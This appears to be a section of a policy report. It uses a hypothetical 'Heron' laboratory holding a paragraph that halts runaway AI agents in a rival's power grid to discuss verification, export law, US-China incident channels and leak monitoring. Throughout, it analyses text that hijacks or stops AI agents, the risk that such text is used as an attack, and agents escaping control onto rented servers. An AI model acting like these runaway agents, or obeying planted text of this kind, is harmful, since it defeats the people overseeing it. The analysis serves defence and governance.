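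1. The host takes two sets of detectors that form a bubble when a neutron hits them. In private, it loads both with the "negative" of a neutron image of a reference warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine.
2. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the warhead they are testing.
3. A neutron beam passes through each warhead and adds its image to the negative.
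4. If the warheads match, every detector ends up with about the same count and the inspectors see a blank. If they differ, a pattern appears.

A host with a fake warhead could load one set to match the fake, but the inspectors would put that set behind the wrong object half the time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) gave calculations suggesting that the method could detect missing material while revealing nothing about an honest host's design.

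The Heron laboratory and its rival could try to build something similar. The laboratory would load its paragraph into an isolated computer, the rival would load a Heron agent, and the screen would show only "stopped" or "still running". To catch a rigged screen, the rival could secretly swap in a different model that the paragraph should not affect. Random answers would be correct in all five of five rounds only once in 32 attempts.

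But a machine programmed to recognise Heron would pass every time. To rule that out, the rival would have to inspect the computer, which contains the paragraph. The bubble detectors avoid this problem because they never hold a readable image of the warhead. An AI agent must read the paragraph to respond to it, so some part of the machine always holds it in plain text.

### Why AI makes the middle options harder

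IBM could strengthen DES by choosing the contents of eight small tables, but a weakness that a model learned in training may be spread across billions of weights, and developers do not know which ones to change. There may therefore be no small repair that protects everyone without revealing the weakness, and a filter would reveal what it blocks.

Sealed tools have the same weakness as the isolated computer. If the laboratory encrypts its paragraph inside a program and sends it to the grid operator, the program still has to show the paragraph to a Heron agent as ordinary text when it runs, and anyone who controls the network or the agent's machine can record it. Breaking the seal directly is also getting easier. Trail of Bits took apart the compiled program Google had supplied with its proof to find out how to fool it, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can reverse-engineer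 closed-source software. The rival would also worry about what else the program does, as Pakistan worried about American locks, because the seal could hide a backdoor as well as the paragraph.

Sealing the method in a tamper-resistant device would make more sense if each Heron system had its own stop code, because the device could then send a reply that worked only once, and a recording of it would be useless.

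The laboratory could keep the paragraph on its own computers and use it on the rival's behalf. But it would need a connection to agents inside the rival's electricity grid, and a government might well prefer a blackout to giving a foreign laboratory that access. Even if the rival agreed, the paragraph would appear in the rival's logs. This arrangement would keep the paragraph secret only where the rival cannot see the agents' input, such as on rented servers in other countries.

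Negative guidance would be no better, because the rival can test its guesses quickly. For a stop method made of text, most of the middle options therefore either reveal the text or take too long. Only warnings, signs, hashes and action on machines outside the rival's control remain useful.

### The Heron case, if the laboratory can protect itself in a week

Suppose the laboratory can put a filter in front of its own agents within seven days, and a test team confirms that the filter also blocks rewritten versions of the paragraph.

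On the first day, the laboratory should send a warning, an instruction to disconnect Heron agents from the grid's controls, and a list of the servers that the copies have rented. It should include a hash of the paragraph, which can later be used to show that the laboratory sent exactly what it had tested. It can also ask the companies that own the foreign servers to switch them off. These steps put the laboratory's own agents at little risk.

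Once the filter works, the laboratory should send the paragraph in full. A sealed version would take days to build, make the rival suspicious and protect very little. A zero-knowledge proof would be pointless, because the rival can test the paragraph on a spare copy of Heron in minutes. But the laboratory should withhold the program that found the paragraph and its notes on why the wording works. The rival can stop the agents without them, and both would help it find new paragraphs that the filter misses.

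If the grid is likely to collapse before the week is up, the laboratory can take its own Heron agents offline and send the paragraph early.

### The Heron case, if it cannot

Suppose the test team gets past every filter by finding a new wording. Sending the paragraph would then give the rival a way to halt the laboratory's agents for as long as the laboratory uses Heron.

The first-day package stays the same, since it reveals little. After that, the laboratory should look for a narrower method that stops the rival's agents but does not work on the laboratory's own systems. For example, the grid's agents may open files with a program that the laboratory does not use, and a flaw in that program could crash the agents. If the laboratory finds such a method and tests confirm that its own systems are safe, it can share that method in full and keep the more dangerous paragraph secret.

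If it finds nothing, it should use the paragraph itself, but only against copies on foreign servers whose owners agree and keep the logs private. Inside the grid, the rival would have to rely on cruder measures that don't require the secret, such as cutting power to the computers that run the agents and operating the equipment by hand. These measures may cause blackouts.

They might also fail, and hospitals might lose power. At that point the laboratory can still make the paragraph less dangerous to itself without a patch, by moving its most important work to a model that the paragraph does not affect. It would lose some convenience and perhaps some customers, but it should accept that loss to end a disaster, and then send the paragraph. If it has agents that it can neither replace nor switch off, and their failure would be as deadly as the rival's blackout, it should keep the paragraph and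 admit that it has a method it cannot share.

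## Clearing, delivering and following up the transfer

Before the Heron laboratory sends its paragraph, it has to find out whether doing so is legal. That depends on the countries involved, so suppose the laboratory is American and the rival is China.

### American export rules on hacking tools

The US Commerce Department controls exports of hacking tools through the Export Administration Regulations. The current rules took effect in March 2022 and follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of weapons and sensitive technology. They define intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that extracts or alters data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside.

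The rules control the equipment and software that generate, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technical know-how for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. They therefore cover a system for launching exploits, but usually not an exploit on its own.

The Heron paragraph does not fit the regulations' definition of software well, because it is ordinary prose and the definition describes programs that a computer can execute. A lawyer could argue that a language model executes the paragraph, but the people who drafted the rules were not thinking of text that works as an instruction to a machine. The program that found the paragraph is closer to what the rules control, because it generates new paragraphs, and so are the laboratory's notes on why the wording works. The laboratory already has good security reasons to withhold both.

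The control on know-how has two exclusions. One covers vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. The other covers cyber incident response, which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The incident response exclusion suits the Heron case better, because the rival would use the flaw rather than fix it.

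Finished tools are harder to send. An exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets exporters send them to most countries without a licence, but it is much narrower for a list of countries that includes China. The laboratory could still use it to send a private company in China a tool for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, but would need a licence to send one to a Chinese government body. The restriction also covers anyone acting on a government's behalf, which might well include a state-owned grid operator.

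The exception also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that the recipient will use the tool on computers without their owners' permission. Some of the runaway agents are on rented servers abroad, so the laboratory should get the server owners' consent first.

The regulations don't cover published information, so the laboratory could post the paragraph publicly without a licence but might need one to give the Chinese government a sealed tool containing it. This exemption protects open research, but it can make publishing a stop method easier than sharing it in a sealed tool, even though publishing is more dangerous.

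### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not access through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

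If a Chinese laboratory held the paragraph while an American grid was failing, the exemption for public technology would cover Heron's weights but not an unpublished method for stopping Heron. The laboratory would have to decide whether the paragraph belonged to a listed technology, and the grid could collapse before registration was complete.

The table gives a likely reading of both sets of rules, which the laboratory's lawyers would need to check.

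| Form of help | American rules, if the recipient is a Chinese government body | China's draft, if the recipient is American |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, or signs of runaway agents | Probably free to send, as incident response | Probably free to send |
| Patch or filter | Probably free, unless the recipient is on a trade blacklist | Depends on whether it contains listed agent technology |
| Running the method for the recipient | Mostly free, if the tool and know-how stay at home | Probably free, if the recipient only gets access online |
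| The paragraph alone | Unclear, but probably free | Unclear |
| Sealed tool that delivers the paragraph | Probably needs a licence | May need registration now and a licence later |
| Program that finds new paragraphs, with notes | Probably needs a licence | The likeliest to need a licence |

Either government could remove much of the doubt by writing an emergency authorisation in advance. The authorisation could cover methods for halting an out-of-control AI system and name the official who can approve a transfer at night.

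### What the United States and China agreed in September 2026

The laboratory also needs someone in China to send the paragraph to. Trump and Xi agreed on a possible route during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

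The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The version quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) contains the same commitments but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text still refers to AI. The difference could matter in an emergency because an official might doubt that a misbehaving grid program counts as a super-intelligence incident.

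Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert.

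Chinese negotiators knew about these gaps. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported them as saying that time had been short and that they planned to take up specific issues in November. The account also listed what remained to be settled: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a government that fails to report. The United States may resist the last item. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

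Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a channel through which either government could swiftly report a serious incident involving its own models. The Heron laboratory has no incident to report, because its own agents are behaving normally. It wants to offer a method for stopping someone else's agents. The governments should therefore let either side open the channel to offer help as well as to report incidents.

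### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for the exchange.

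Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

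The clearest reported result was an agreement between the two leaders that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

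On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. Officials may have met privately, or may regard the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Either way, they have not published who would answer an alert. The leaders' next chance to settle this is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Until they do, a holder should plan as if the channel does not work.

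### Earlier talks and hotlines

The two countries had tried official AI talks once before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included AI safety specialists and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, which objected to American limits on chip exports. Both sides called the talks constructive, but the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. That November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

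The 2026 dialogue began in a different part of government, with a first session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This helps because Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, meet often and report to their leaders. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks, and neither man runs a team that could test a stop method.

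The United States and Russia made a more practical arrangement in June 2013, when Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three separate communication links for computer security.

| Link | Who was at each end | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The two national computer emergency teams | Regular exchange of information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other country |
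| Written | The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had exchanged messages about missiles and arms control since the 1980s | Urgent questions about a serious incident, at any hour |
| Voice | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council | A crisis that needed a conversation |

This design separated the engineers' work from the politicians' and used a message centre that was already staffed day and night. Relations collapsed the following year, after Russia annexed Crimea, but the written link stayed open. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the American presidential election.

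Direct lines to Beijing have been less reliable. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts when American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the new alert system would need shared vulnerabilities but not strategic trust. Shared vulnerabilities may be enough for a warning, but someone who receives a stop method also has to believe that it is safe to use.

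### Sending a stop method through a channel built for warnings

An official could read the Heron paragraph aloud in a minute, so any telephone line could carry it. But the official who answers in Beijing probably does not run the grid's computers and would have to pass the message on, and everyone who relays it can copy it. The laboratory may not be able to call at all. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok that the proposed system leaves out private companies, although they build the models and are likely to find the stop methods.

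The channel would be most useful for introducing the people who need to talk.

1. The American government sends a warning and states that a remedy may exist. It does this before anyone uses the remedy, so that the halt does not look like an attack.
2. It asks for a named engineer who can disconnect the agents and test a method on an isolated copy of Heron. The two governments agree on who else may see the method.
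3. The laboratory sends that engineer an encrypted file and gives the key by telephone. No AI agent should open the file. If a ministry used Heron to sort or translate its mail, the paragraph would stop that system first.
4. The engineer checks the file's hash against one that arrived through the official channel.
5. The engineer reports the test result before using the paragraph on the grid, and lists every web page and file where it will appear.
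6. Both sides set a date for removing those copies, so that they do not go on stopping other people's agents after the emergency.

The first two steps need only what the September agreement promised. The others need a technical link like the Russian one. The two countries' computer emergency teams could provide it, and could practise beforehand with a harmless paragraph written for a model that nobody uses. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. A rehearsal would be one such exchange, and would also test whether anyone answers in the middle of the night.

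### Why a rival might refuse to run the method

A recipient who gets the message still has to consider why an adversary would send it. Pakistan feared that American nuclear locks might contain a kill switch, and in 2025 China raised a similar concern about American AI chips.

On 31 July that year, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor allowing remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a built-in kill switch would be a flaw that hackers could find.

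Reber identified a good commercial reason for Nvidia not to install a kill switch, but that could not prove that none existed. An inspector can find a backdoor in a chip with billions of transistors, but cannot easily rule one out. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. China also had an economic reason to be suspicious, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's newer H200 chips while it tried to develop its own, according to AsiaOne.

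A country choosing chips can wait for a domestic product, but one whose grid is failing may have no other remedy, which makes a refusal more harmful. But a hostile sender would know that the emergency also gives the rival less time to inspect what it receives.

The rival's engineers can verify much more by inspecting a paragraph than by inspecting a chip. They can read it, test it on hundreds of isolated Heron agents, and record what each agent does before it stops. They can also delete sentences until they find the shortest version that works, or rewrite the paragraph in their own words. If their own version stops the agents, they no longer have to trust the laboratory's wording.

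A sealed tool is harder to check. Engineers can watch which files it opens and which computers it contacts, but it might behave differently on a certain date or after receiving a signal. A retrained copy of Heron would be even harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear inspection, which relies on physical measurements. Inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Researchers have no comparable instrument for finding a planted stop phrase in a model's weights.

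The rival can't learn the laboratory's intentions by inspecting the method. The laboratory may know other ways to stop Heron and have disclosed the one it needs least. It may also have sent the method partly to learn where the rival uses Heron. The rival can limit what it gives away by testing on its own machines and reporting only whether the method worked. The laboratory should accept such a report, even though it would like to know more.

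### Protecting the holder's systems and telling allies

After the laboratory has protected its own agents or taken them offline, it should test the paragraph and several rewritten versions on the systems it believes are safe before it sends anything. These tests could reveal a Heron agent inside a supplier's product, which an inventory can easily miss.

Allies who use Heron also need notice, but sending them a filter would reveal the paragraph. The laboratory can instead tell them to keep their Heron agents away from outside text from a certain hour, or to switch them off. It can then send the filter when the rival receives the paragraph. An ally that learns of the transfer only after its own agents have stopped may reasonably conclude that the laboratory put a rival's safety ahead of its own.

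The laboratory can also mark each copy it sends by changing a few words that don't affect how the paragraph works, so that every recipient gets a slightly different version. It tests each version before sending it. If a copy later turns up somewhere else, the wording suggests whose copy leaked. A careful thief would rewrite the text and remove the mark, so an unmarked copy doesn't rule out any recipient as the source.

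### What to watch for afterwards

The laboratory can most easily watch for attacks by running a few Heron agents with no important work and letting them read the kinds of pages its real agents read. If one stops, the laboratory can recover the text that stopped it. Leaks to third parties are harder to detect, though companies that rent out servers may notice agents halting in groups. If the rival begins deploying its systems in riskier ways, the only signs may be its public announcements and purchases.

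The laboratory cannot take the paragraph back, but it can still respond to each sign.

| Sign | Likely explanation | What the holder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's agents stop at a page on the rival's list | The rescue left copies behind | Ask the rival to remove the page, and block it in the meantime |
| They stop at a new page that their work often takes them to | Somebody is using the paragraph as an attack | Move important work to a model it does not affect, save the evidence, and demand an explanation through the channel |
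| A similar paragraph gives an order other than to stop | Somebody has learned to steer Heron | Take Heron agents away from outside text and warn every known user and server company |
| The marked wording appears in a third country or on a public website | Somebody leaked or stole a copy | Stop relying on secrecy, release the filter publicly and tell Heron's developer |
| The rival's runaway agents no longer stop | They have been changed, or a filter now protects them | Ask what changed, and return to disconnecting machines |
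| The rival reconnects its agents quickly or gives them more of the grid to run | It is relying on the remedy | Warn it that the paragraph may fail next time, offer monitoring methods, and hold back further exploits |

Some of these responses have drawbacks. Releasing the filter reveals the paragraph, so it makes sense only once the paragraph is no longer secret. An accusation may be wrong, because someone else could have found similar wording independently. The laboratory should ask the rival about a leak before blaming the rival publicly, unless an attack is under way.

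Withholding future help is the main penalty available. Microsoft did this in 2025, when it told Chinese security firms less about new flaws, but it could not retrieve details it had already sent. The penalty is weakest against a rival that does not expect to need more help. If another emergency began, the laboratory might have to choose between enforcing the penalty and stopping the agents.

Riskier deployment calls for a different response, because the rival may not have broken any promise. The most persuasive warning is that developers are training agents to ignore strangers' instructions, so Heron's next version may not respond to the paragraph at all. The laboratory can offer to repeat the isolated test whenever the rival changes its model, so that if the paragraph has stopped working, the grid's operators find out before they need it.
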